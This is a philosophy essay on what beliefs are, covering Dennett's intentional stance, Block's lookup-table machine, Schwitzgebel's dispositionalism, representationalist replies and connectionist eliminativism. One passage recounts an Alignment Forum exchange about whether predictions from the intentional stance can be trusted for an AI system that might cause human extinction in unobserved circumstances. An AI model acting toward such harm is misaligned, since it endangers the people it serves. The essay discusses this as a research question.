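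Fodor thinks explicit cases are central, and that we stretch the word "belief" to cover the others. This view may suit a scientific theory, but it is less helpful for a proposal about what ordinary speakers claim.

The program's behaviour also gives us reason to doubt that it thinks it should get its queen out early. Suppose we start a game from an unusual position in which the pawns can attack at once. Someone who thought she should get her queen out early would still look for a way to do it. On Cummins's description, the program would attack with its pawns and keep its queen back. "It prefers to attack with its least valuable piece" predicts the program's moves better than "it thinks it should get its queen out early", so by Dennett's standard the belief is not part of the best interpretation.

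Chandler prefers to say that the program has a tacit *desire* to get its queen out early. He thinks we can ascribe such a desire when the purpose of the behaviour is to bring about the result, even if no inner state stands for that result. That might work for a fungus that traps worms to eat them. But early queen moves are usually bad chess, and in Cummins's version they are a side effect of two other preferences, so it is hard to see why they would be the purpose of the program's behaviour.

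None of this shows that attitudes in general must be explicit. Another program that doesn't store the instruction either might bring its queen out whenever it could, and stop after losing badly because of it. The ascription would then let us predict a great deal, and we would have to decide whether to call the program's tendency a belief. If the tendency could affect only queen moves, it would also fail the integration condition, much as the contraction rule in Ana's language faculty does.

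### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers listing every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and storing the list in a machine. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the present one and prints the next line.

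Suppose the judge types that there was one beer in the fridge and that Ben has drunk it. Ten minutes later she asks whether she needs to go to the shop, and the machine sensibly replies that she does if she wants a beer. It produced this reply by matching one long string of characters against others and copying what came next, without working anything out. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that we are admiring the intelligence of its programmers.

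This is a problem for any view on which only behaviour matters, because the machine is disposed to reply sensibly to whatever the judge might type. The intentional stance would predict its replies very well, and no simpler method would do as well unless we had the list. There is also a real pattern in what the machine says, because it has the same short description as what a person would say, even though the machine stores its conversations one by one, as you might send the 900 dots one by one.

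One reply is that nobody could build it. If there were a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, and the judge had thirty turns, the machine would need replies for about

1000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰

different sequences of remarks. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything we ever meet that can converse this well must therefore work in some other way, and good conversation is still evidence that there is more going on inside than looking up answers.

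This is enough to defend the stance as a practical method. It is not enough to defend Dennett's claim about what belief *is*, which ought to give the right answer about a machine that could exist only in a much larger universe. (Dennett might answer that he doesn't care about such machines. In that case he has told us how to recognise believers in our world, but not what makes them believers.)

Another reply is that a believer must have the right kind of internal organisation. Dennett himself says that his criterion "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer", and explains this with a thermostat. A simple thermostat has a state that we might call a belief that the room is too cold. If we connected the thermostat to a water tank instead, the same state would be about the water level. If we gave it a camera, some facts about geography, and the ability to choose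 its fuel and buy it from the cheapest dealer, each of its states could arise in more ways and have more effects. The device would then no longer work if we just connected it to a tank. With enough such additions, only one interpretation of its states would be practical.

This is a plausible account of how a thermostat could come to have beliefs about a room, but it shows only that versatile behaviour ordinarily comes with a rich internal organisation. Block's machine is versatile without such organisation. To deny that the machine has beliefs, an interpretivist has to add a requirement, perhaps that a believer must generate its responses from something much smaller than a list of them. This requirement seems sensible, but anyone who adds it gives up the claim that behaviour alone determines who has beliefs.

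It doesn't follow that beliefs must be explicit representations, because Block's machine is full of explicit text. It must contain the sentence "There is no beer in the fridge" an enormous number of times. But the machine lacks integration, since each copy helps to produce one reply in one possible conversation. If we altered a copy, the machine would say something odd at that point and behave normally everywhere else. By contrast, a single phone call from Ben about the last beer can change everything Ana does about beer. So the machine seems to support the integration condition more directly than it supports explicit storage.

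### Predicting what has never happened before

The two interpretations of the chess program agreed about every ordinary game but disagreed about an unusual one, a problem that matters beyond this case. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), led to an exchange about this problem. The post recommends asking how well the intentional stance predicts an AI system instead of whether the system is really an agent.

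Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this isn't enough for arguments about dangerous AI, which concern what a system would do in circumstances that no one has observed. Even if the intentional stance has predicted a system well so far, none of those cases involved human extinction, so it's unclear why we should trust it when it predicts that the system will cause extinction. Shah thinks we need other evidence, for example about the system's mechanisms or the kinds of behaviour that training tends to produce.

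jbkjr answered that we can require an interpretation to predict new situations as well as familiar ones. But an interpretation that did this reliably would have to reflect the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, so we would need further assumptions about how the system works. Shah agreed. jbkjr still thinks that the stance explains what we mean by "agent", and that facts about mechanisms only tell us when we can rely on it.

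Dennett can say that his definition covers what a system *would* do, including in situations that haven't come up. If the program leaves its queen at home when its pawns can attack, then it never had the belief about its queen. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has seen only ordinary games predict what the program will do next, which she could do better by reading its code.

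We rarely notice this problem with people, because we know that they are built much like us and have seen how they behave in many situations. Ben can safely assume that Ana would look elsewhere for a beer if the fridge were broken. If he had only ever seen a machine go to the fridge at nine, he would need to know something about how it works before assuming the same of it.

### Does interpretivism ascribe too much?

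In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretivism ascribes mental states far too freely. From the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, a language model wants to answer our questions, and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to look for dust. DeVita thinks these words imply a psychology that belongs to living things, and that they may make sense of a machine's behaviour while giving a false picture of what produces it.

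DeVita adds that our readiness to attribute a mind to a language model is poor evidence that it has one. Human mindreading probably evolved to deal with creatures that have brains like ours, so it could easily go wrong with something very different. This warning is useful, but Dennett's test is whether an interpretation *predicts* well, not whether it comes naturally. Someone might be convinced that a chatbot is fond of her and still be quite wrong about what it will say next.

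The main objection depends on what "knows" and "wants" imply. DeVita says that Deep Blue might be "crunching state transition data instead of pondering chess moves". But one could also say that a grandmaster's neurons are only passing signals. We need a reason to think that the computational description rules out the psychological one, and an interpretivist will deny that "knows" implies anything about neurons. DeVita has a stronger case against saying that the vacuum cleaner wants to find dust. Someone who wanted to find dust would look under the rug, whereas the machine just covers the floor. But Dennett could also reject this ascription, because it predicts the machine's behaviour badly.

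David Chalmers has proposed *quasi-interpretivism* as a compromise, on which a system has a "quasi-belief" that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. This leaves open whether it has a genuine belief. DeVita finds such ascriptions hollow, because they could miss rich internal states unlike anything in human psychology.

DeVita's alternative is to draw "cognitive graphs", which link a query to stored information and then to an output. If a system returns the one true answer to the query, it is in a K-state, the counterpart of knowledge. A B-state, the counterpart of belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. A D-state, the counterpart of desire, ranks possible outputs by some goal. This avoids the words DeVita distrusts, but it doesn't obviously tell us more about what is inside the system. Block's machine also takes queries, consults stored information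 and returns true answers, and nothing in the sketch clearly stops it from having K-states. "Quasi-belief" seems a reasonable name for what we can establish from behaviour alone, provided that we also look for what behaviour can't establish.

### How the stance and the proposal fit together

If the intentional stance and the explicit-representation proposal are both accounts of what belief *is*, they are rivals. They disagree about a creature that would behave just like Ana in every situation but has no separate state about beer. Dennett would say that the creature believes there is beer in the fridge, while the proposal implies that it doesn't. Block's machine gives us reason to think that Dennett's condition isn't enough for belief. But a creature with well-integrated states, rather than a list of answers, could have everything that Block's example seems to show is needed without having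 a separate state for each belief.

Dennett and Fodor might instead be answering different questions. Klempner illustrates this with an example Dennett took from Fodor. Asked why Wheaties are the breakfast of champions, a dietician may say that they contain vitamins, and a philosopher may say that plenty of champions eat them. The dietician gives a cause, while the philosopher explains what it takes for something to *be* the breakfast of champions. Similarly, Dennett could be right about what we mean when we say that Ana believes something, and Fodor about what produces the behaviour that makes it true. Klempner adds that Dennett thinks his own answer makes Fodor's very unlikely, but the two answers don't contradict each other.

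This division of labour fits Curry's conclusions about ascribers, and the proposal still has the same problem. Ben would not be *claiming* that Ana has an explicit representation, even if she has one and his prediction comes true because of it.

Finally, the success of the stance could be evidence for inner representations. In a passage from *True Believers* that jbkjr quotes, Dennett distinguishes the claim that behaviour has a real pattern from the claim that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. He thinks nobody can reasonably doubt the pattern in behaviour, but the pattern in the brain is only a hypothesis.

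Dennett uses another grid of dots to show that a pattern can appear without being produced by the rule that describes it. The computer scatters black dots most thickly around five points along each row. Then it repeatedly picks a small group of neighbouring dots at random and gives them all the colour that most of them already have. Five black bars gradually appear, almost like those in the original grid, although the computer never follows the rule "ten black, ten white". Dennett and Paul Churchland think something similar happens with belief. On their view, brain states are complicated and continuous, and they look like distinct beliefs because we have to express them in distinct words.

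So we can't infer separate inner beliefs just because it is useful to talk about separate beliefs. But the two grids are not exactly alike. When the computer prints bars by the rule, their edges nearly always fall at the tenth dot, the twentieth and so on, while the bars that emerge from scattered dots more often have an edge one place to the left or right. Someone who looked closely at these irregularities could make a good guess at which process produced a grid. Similarly, we could learn about people's minds from the ways they fall short of the rational pattern, for instance if they say one thing and keep doing another.

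## Dispositionalism and the evidence from psychology

If someone says one thing and keeps doing another, it can seem wrong to say that she believes what she says and equally wrong to say that she doesn't. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, developed a theory with such people in mind. On his view, having a belief is like having a personality trait. If we know that someone gets angry at small provocations, cools off slowly after a fight and is easily frustrated, we don't need to look inside her to know that she is hot-tempered.

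Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its *dispositional stereotype*, or profile. To believe that p is to match the profile for believing that p, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. Each disposition links a trigger to a response. Part of the profile for Ana's belief that there is beer in the fridge would be:

- behavioural dispositions: if she wants a beer, she goes to the fridge; if a thirsty guest arrives, she offers one; if someone asks whether there is any beer, she says yes;
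- cognitive dispositions: if she wonders whether there is any alcohol in the flat, she concludes that there is; if she writes a shopping list, she leaves beer off it;
- experiential dispositions (Schwitzgebel's word is "phenomenal"): if she opens the fridge and finds no beer, she feels surprised; if she thinks about the evening ahead, she may say to herself, "There's beer in the fridge."

Nobody could finish this list, and Schwitzgebel thinks no single item on it is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of these dispositions Ana has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say she has the belief.

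The dispositions hold only if all else is equal. If Ana is stingy with her beer, she may tell the guest that there isn't any. This doesn't count against her belief, because she would still go to the fridge herself and still be surprised to find it empty. But if she had understood the question, had no wish to lie and still said no, we would expect her to depart from the profile in many other ways. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate good excuses from genuine departures, but he points out that the same is true of ordinary generalisations, such as that traffic in Los Angeles slows down at five on weekdays unless there is a holiday or a freak snowstorm.

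The profile mentions what Ana *wants*, so it doesn't define belief without reference to other mental states, and Schwitzgebel isn't trying to do that. A desire for beer would presumably have its own profile, including going where she believes the beer is and being pleased to get it.

Gilbert Ryle had already described belief as a disposition that shows itself in many ways. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people so, skates warily, shudders and dwells on possible disasters. Ryle's list includes feelings, but philosophers usually associate him with behaviourism, which tries to explain states of mind by outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel counts feelings such as surprise in their own right, rather than trying to explain states of mind by behaviour, so an actor who only *looked*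 surprised would lack that part of the profile.

Dispositionalism is also close to the intentional stance, since both locate belief in a pattern and neither requires a stored representation. But Dennett looks for behaviour that makes sense if we treat someone as rational, while Schwitzgebel compares Ana, including what she experiences, with the profile for a particular belief. The two views could therefore differ on whether Block's machine, which takes its answers from a list of conversations, has beliefs. The machine gives the answers a believer would give, but presumably it feels no surprise and draws no conclusions.

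In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) imagines an alien called Alpha-1 whose inner workings are unknown to us. It says there is beer in the fridge, goes there when it wants one, thinks "there's beer in the fridge, yes!" and is surprised if there is none. Schwitzgebel thinks this is enough for belief, whatever Alpha-1's cognitive architecture (the way its mind stores and processes information), a position he calls *superficialism*. A representationalist could reply that the full set of dispositions is only very good evidence of a suitable inner state. To test this reply, we would have to open Alpha-1 up, find no state that meant there was beer in the fridge, and ask whether we should stop saying that it believes there is. If we only want to predict what Alpha-1 will do, it's hard to see why we should.

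### Which belief got Ana off the sofa?

Schwitzgebel also has three objections to a strong version of the theory that beliefs are stored representations. He associates this version with Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum and sets it out in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2025). On this version, believing that p normally requires a stored representation with the content p, and the representation is either present or absent. Actions and inferences come from retrieving specific representations and not others with closely related contents.

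Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, asks which representation causes a person's action. Ana may have got up because she believed that there was beer in the fridge, that there was beer on the door shelf, that there were three or four bottles of Norden in the door, or that there was beer in the usual place unless Ben had drunk it. If the candidates varied in nine ways, such as place, brand and number, with ten options for each, there would be a billion of them. On the strong view, some definite set of these, whether exactly one or exactly 37, caused her to get up. Schwitzgebel finds this as implausible as the idea that one precisely worded sentence gives the cause of the First World War. If Ben says that Ana thinks there is beer in the fridge, it would be absurd to tell him he is wrong because she thinks there is Norden on the door shelf.

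A representationalist can answer that Ana has one rich representation, perhaps a labelled map of the fridge, and that all these sentences describe it roughly. Similarly, Moore and Botterill (2023) defend representationalism in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* by pointing to the variety of formats in which people store beliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that a labelled map may be too complex for working memory, which can hold only a little at once. If only part of the map becomes active, the representationalist must still say which part. It is also unclear where the map would end, since Ana has beliefs about the ketchup, the kitchen table and the shop that sold it.

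Schwitzgebel seems right that no single sentence has to be the correct one. But if we could edit the map, we could still find out which of its features mattered. If we moved the bottle from the door to the bottom shelf, Ana would still get up, but she would reach for a different shelf. If we removed the bottle, she would stay on the sofa. So "there is beer in the fridge" explains why she got up, and "it's on the door shelf" explains where she reached. If her planning never used what the map shows about the oven, the oven was not her reason. Representationalists can therefore still distinguish the reason Ana acted on from one she merely had, which is the best feature of their account. But they have to relax the content condition, because no state in her need have exactly the content that Ben reported.

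### Stored beliefs and derivable ones

Once we relax the content condition, most beliefs are tacit. Representationalists distinguish tacit beliefs from *core* beliefs, which people have stored. If Ana has stored the content that there are four bottles of Norden on the door shelf, she can quickly derive that there are fewer than five, fewer than six, that there is beer in the fridge, and so on.

Schwitzgebel thinks this distinction creates more problems than it solves. Even if Ana stored just 1% of a billion beliefs about the beer, she would need ten million representations for one small set of facts. Fodor treated tacit beliefs as an exception, but on these figures nearly all our beliefs would be tacit. And when Ben says what Ana believes, he doesn't know or care which of her beliefs are core.

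It is also hard to say how easily someone must be able to derive a content in order to believe it. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Schwitzgebel points out that most of us didn't *believe* this before doing the sum, but were only disposed to come to believe it. He adds that if two of someone's representations contradict each other, every proposition follows from them, so that person would arguably have a tacit belief in every proposition.

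The problem about contradictions seems manageable, because what matters is which inferences Ana would actually make. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton showed that people can have conflicting beliefs without ever combining them. The example of 112 is harder. A representationalist could require the derivation to take almost no work, much as Kirsh does for explicitness, but any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Dispositionalism gives a more natural answer, based on what would surprise a person. Someone who hadn't done the sum wouldn't be surprised to hear that 112 bottles exactly fill a set of crates that hold three each, whereas Ana would be astonished to find 112 bottles in her fridge.

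In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) say they think people literally believe only what they have stored, and that psychologists can find out what this is. Other things being equal, making an inference takes longer than activating a stored representation. Someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should therefore be quicker to agree with this than to agree that there are fewer than 127. They accept that we can't just time people's answers, since it may take you longer to remember an old password than to work out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate the effect of storage from the time it takes to process the words.

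Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that any respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". If Ana hasn't stored the content that there are fewer than 127 planets, Ben is strictly wrong to say she believes it, even though he can predict her answers perfectly. Like Fodor, they propose a theory of what beliefs are, not of what Ben means when he ascribes one.

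### Between believing and not believing

In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel 2022), Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the last name of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it easily. Later he could only have picked it out from a list, and less and less reliably, until he forgot it. There was no precise moment at which he lost the belief. A dispositionalist can say that he gradually stopped matching the belief's dispositional profile. But if a representation is either in storage or not, it seems there must have been a precise moment when he lost it.

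Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that *access* to a stored representation comes in degrees even if storage does not. More or fewer systems may be able to use it, for example, and retrieving it may be easier or harder. If Schwitzgebel could recognise the name but not recall it, he still had it in storage. Schwitzgebel himself concedes that the yes-or-no picture comes from metaphors like the belief box and isn't built into representationalism. Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, argues that a theory like Fodor's can also allow for degrees of confidence. (In-between belief is something different. If Ana is 60% sure that there is beer in the fridge, she may fit the profile of someone who is 60% sure perfectly well.)

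Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, her black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student says something insightful than when a white or Asian student does. Her bias affects how she marks essays, leads discussions and judges job applicants. She may know that she is biased and try to change.

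Philosophers have suggested at least four accounts of what Juliet believes. She might believe what she sincerely judges, while her other reactions come from a more habitual state that Tamar Gendler calls *alief*. She might instead believe what those reactions suggest, switch between the two beliefs, or hold both at once. Schwitzgebel rejects all four. He compares Juliet to a computer that works well except after printing, which we can't simply call stable or unstable. If we want to know which side she will take in a debate, we can fairly say that she believes in equality, but if a black student wants advice about whether to take her class, we can fairly say that she doesn't. *Lack of Attitude* (2026), a chapter that criticises both dispositionalism and representationalism, proposes that belief ascriptions are idealised models. That might also explain why a simple answer about Juliet is useful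 in one setting and misleading in another.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that someone like Juliet has stored both beliefs, in separate fragments. She draws on the egalitarian one when she speaks and makes conscious plans, and on the racist one in low-level behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Schwitzgebel objects that calling her beliefs contradictory tells us very little until we say how she acts in which circumstances, and that once we have said this, we have described her dispositions. The objection isn't quite fair, because the fragments are meant to explain *why* her reactions divide as they do. But the explanation doesn't fit Juliet especially well, because she is also biased when she marks essays and chooses an office manager, which take conscious thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would need a way to tell, other than from her behaviour, which fragment she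 is using.

If storage is enough for belief, people also have some strange beliefs. According to Schwitzgebel, Mandelbaum holds that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you will believe it even after you have rejected it as absurd, because you have stored the content and it has begun to influence your thinking. The integration condition avoids this result, because stored content isn't one of your beliefs if it has only slight effects and you can't use it to plan or to answer questions. The condition also allows Juliet to be an in-between case, since a representation may be available to some of her reasoning and not to the rest. In-between belief is therefore mainly a problem for representationalists who leave this condition out.

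### The laws of belief

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that psychologists must discover what that relation is by finding laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Philosophers call this approach *psychofunctionalism*. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose, among other laws, that people acquire beliefs automatically, that evidence against a belief feels unpleasant, and that people revise their beliefs to get rid of this feeling, often irrationally. They argue that a theory of representations can explain such laws and that dispositionalism can't.

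Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, among other experiments, a card-sorting task that they credit to 1956 work by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, though they give no figures. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs are much faster, and make fewer mistakes, than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of people's beliefs about the task. Everyone recognises a spade as a spade, but people given the negative instruction must then translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart".

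Saying that one group is disposed to sort more slowly doesn't explain much. But the sorters have just heard their instruction and may be repeating it to themselves. The experiment is therefore evidence for structured representations in thoughts that people are having at the time. It is weaker evidence for them in a standing belief like Ana's, which she has even when she is asleep.

The most famous experiment on their list concerns *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having conflicting beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a tedious task that included turning pegs. They then offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Afterwards, everyone rated how enjoyable the task had been, from −5 to +5. The three groups had 20 students each, and the average rating was +1.35 among those who had lied for $1, −0.05 among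 those who had lied for $20, and −0.45 among those who hadn't lied.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20, a lot of money in 1959, was a good enough reason to lie. A student who had lied for $1 had to reconcile this with his belief that he was a good person. He could do so by deciding that the task had been fun, because that would mean he hadn't lied.

Later evidence for this explanation is mixed. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a similar experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote essays against their own opinion, and the researchers emphasised to some of these that they were free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that they had no choice. The researchers found no significant difference. People who had argued against their own opinion ended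 up closer to the view they had argued for than people who had written about something neutral, but this may have had little to do with dissonance.

Even if the theory is correct, a dispositionalist can accept the law by reading it as the claim that people who lie for a small reward come to match more of the profile for believing that the task was fun. The ratings measure only one part of that profile, namely what the students would say on a questionnaire. To find out whether they believed the task was fun, Schwitzgebel would also want to know whether they looked forward to turning more pegs.

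A 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues is more directly relevant to structure. They showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to be aware of it. This made people quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 didn't speed up their responses to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people unconsciously infer Q from "if P then Q" and P because of the form of these thoughts.

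They don't give the size of the effect or say whether anyone has replicated it, and there may be a simpler explanation. As they point out, psychologists have firmly established that reading "doctor" makes people quicker to recognise "nurse". People might likewise form an association from 3 to 8 because they have just read the numbers in that order. Researchers could check this with the sentence "There is an 8 if there is a 3". It is also doubtful that the participants *believed* the sentence, which they may only have accepted for the sake of the task.

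### What lies behind the dispositions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also have an argument that doesn't depend on any particular experiment. A fragile glass breaks because something hits it and because of its structure, not because of its fragility alone. They think the only plausible candidates for the corresponding structure in a believer are mental representations, since no type of brain state seems to correspond to a given belief. But if representations cause our actions, they see no reason to say that belief is anything else.

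Schwitzgebel answers with the example of extraversion. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she enjoys parties, but it would be silly to insist that she has an internal switch set to "E". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that traits help us predict people. We can expect a conscientious person not to leave dirty dishes in the sink, for example. But they think the parts that interact to produce her behaviour include her beliefs and not her conscientiousness.

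The question is whether belief is more like water or more like extraversion. Chemists found the same structure in nearly everything that people called water, so it made sense to identify water with that structure. If psychologists found one kind of stored representation behind nearly all our beliefs, it would make sense to identify belief with that kind of representation. If they found sentences behind some beliefs, maps behind others, and behind the rest something complicated that didn't correspond to anything we would say, belief would look more like extraversion.

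Some of the laws on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list may still be easier to explain with representations. In the *sleeper effect*, people reject a claim because it comes from an unreliable source, but find it more convincing as time passes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask how a disposition could grow stronger if nobody exercises it. Dispositions can change without being exercised, as when a rubber band becomes more brittle in a drawer. But if people store the claim and gradually lose its connection to the source, that would explain why it becomes more convincing rather than less. A dispositionalist can accept this explanation, though it comes from a theory about what people store.

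### Findings that would tell the views apart

Superficialism is partly a recommendation about how to use the word "believes", which no experiment could refute directly. But Schwitzgebel is also betting that people don't store and retrieve simple contents like "there's beer in the fridge", and evidence could show that he is wrong. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he said that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that people have when they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school. In 2022 he said more cautiously that the success of a theory like Mandelbaum's would weaken the argument for superficialism but might not destroy it.

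Psychologists could make the reaction-time test more convincing by varying what people learn. Half the participants could learn that Ana's bottle is to the left of Ben's, and the other half that Ben's is to the right of Ana's. A week later, everyone would judge both sentences. If people store one content and derive the other, each group should be faster with the sentence it learned. Since both groups would read the same two sentences, the difficulty of the words couldn't explain this pattern. If people were about as fast with both sentences, that would suggest they had stored something more like a picture. The researchers would also have to rule out that people were just remembering the wording, perhaps by testing them with paraphrases.

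Cases like Juliet's could provide evidence too. If her biased reactions all depend on one stored representation, whatever makes her fairer at marking essays should tend to make her fairer at hiring. If she has many separate habits, they could change one at a time.

Schwitzgebel (1999), in *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, thinks that children spend some time in between not understanding false beliefs and understanding them. He would therefore expect equally good tests to give different ages for when children begin to understand. If a child acquires this understanding by storing a particular representation, she should do so at a specific age, and tests that give another age must be too easy or too hard. The results from infants and three-year-olds fit the gradual view quite well. However, a representationalist can say that young children have stored the representation but can't yet use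 it in every task.

The most informative experiment would be to change a single state in Ana, as with the sentences on Stich's imaginary screen, and see what else changes. If we had to change each of her dispositions about the beer separately, or if removing her belief about the beer disturbed hundreds of unrelated beliefs, we would have little reason to say she had a separate representation of the beer. Nobody can yet do this experiment on a particular belief in a human brain.

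## Whether a neural network can hold separate beliefs

Researchers can read and adjust every connection in an artificial neural network, so they can try to change one belief and see what else changes. But such networks once looked like evidence against separate beliefs. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people have no beliefs.

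Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion is a form of eliminativism. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, divide that view into four claims: that "belief" and "desire" are terms of an everyday theory of the mind, that this theory is seriously mistaken, that a mature science of the mind won't use those terms, and that beliefs and desires don't exist. The last claim doesn't follow just from the theory being mistaken. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, is a different case, because chemists decided it had never existed. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart. They ask whether the new theory contains anything we could identify with the old theory's entities, and they admit that the answer is a judgement call.

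### What a belief would have to be

According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology treats beliefs as states that have content, cause behaviour and other attitudes, and are separable from one another, a combination they call *propositional modularity*.

Beliefs are separable partly because people can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also cause an action while another plays no part in it. Ana may go to the kitchen because she believes there is beer there, and not because she believes there is an oven there. The same is true of reasoning. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either fact that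 the butler is lying, and we assume that he used one, the other or both.

### Sixteen sentences and four hidden units

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to judge whether sentences about animals were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Each unit has a level of activation and passes it on through connections of different strengths, or *weights*. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 connections.

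They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Ten of their 16 sentences were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and a *bias* for each unit (a number added to its input) until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the correct answers for two sentences that were not in its training, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false), so it had learned more than a list.

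No single part of this network stores the information that dogs have fur. When the network receives that sentence, many weights and several hidden units help produce the answer, and they also help produce the answers about cats and fish. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular sentence played a causal role.

They then trained Network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth sentence. The differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and none of them corresponded to the new sentence. In a model of memory with one labelled node for each fact, by contrast, they could have added a node and changed nothing else. Both networks have the information that dogs have fur, as countless others could, but these networks need not share any feature that we could describe in terms of weights and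 units. If people's memories were like this, those who believe that dogs have fur would not form a psychological kind, and there could be no psychological laws about them.

The argument, in a form close to the one its critics use, is this.

1. Folk psychology treats beliefs as separable states that have content and cause things.
2. No distinct part of a network like A represents any one proposition.
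3. So no representation of one proposition can play a causal role of its own in the network.
4. So if human memory works like this, folk psychology is wrong and there are no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like Network A, then people don't have beliefs. They take no view on whether it does. Anyone who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same conditional to conclude that human memory doesn't work like Network A. The argument also covers only networks proposed as psychological theories in their own right, not networks that merely run a more traditional system, as a computer's circuits run a word processor.

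However, Network A is poorly suited to testing for anything like Clouseau's inference. It takes in one sentence and outputs a verdict. It never combines two pieces of information to reach a third, so we couldn't ask which of them it had used even if it stored each one in its own unit. Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but some of what they attribute to overlapping storage may be due to the network's simplicity.

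### Where the critics disagree

One group of critics denies premise 2. They accept that no single weight stores a proposition but look for separable states in the network's activity. When "Dogs have fur" goes into Network A, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point. Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins both suggested that these points encode the propositions. Andy Clark also defended beliefs by looking above the level of single weights.

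Ramsey and colleagues reply that patterns of activity are too brief to be beliefs, since a person has countless standing beliefs at once and a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested using the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern when given the sentence, which is more durable. But the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues can't see how one could be active while another stayed idle.

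A network that reasons in several steps could meet this objection. Suppose that, while reaching its conclusion about the butler, it produces a pattern of activity for the closed hotel that influences the next step, but produces none for the train. Then it used its information about the hotel, even if the same weights could have produced either pattern. Its occurrent beliefs would be patterns of activity, and its standing beliefs would depend on the weights. This explains how one belief can influence a conclusion without another doing so, but not how the network could lose one belief and keep the rest.

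In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan (1995) accepts premise 2 for networks like A but denies that step 3 follows. A representation spread over many units can still have effects, and nobody has shown otherwise. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In genetics, the gene is a distinct thing with its own effect on the body, although the complex of chemical structures that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

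Egan also thinks premise 1 is true only on a modest reading. Folk psychology is committed to "something like" propositional modularity, but not to any view about how the brain achieves it. Six-year-olds are competent at ascribing beliefs, and there is no evidence that they have opinions about the inner structure of causes. Egan does think that ordinary people regard beliefs as inner causes, which Curry doubts. Egan imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martian scientists control its movements remotely. The robot would have no beliefs of its own causing its behavior, and if most people turned out to be like this, folk psychology would be false. Nothing we might learn about weights and units would show folk psychology to be false.

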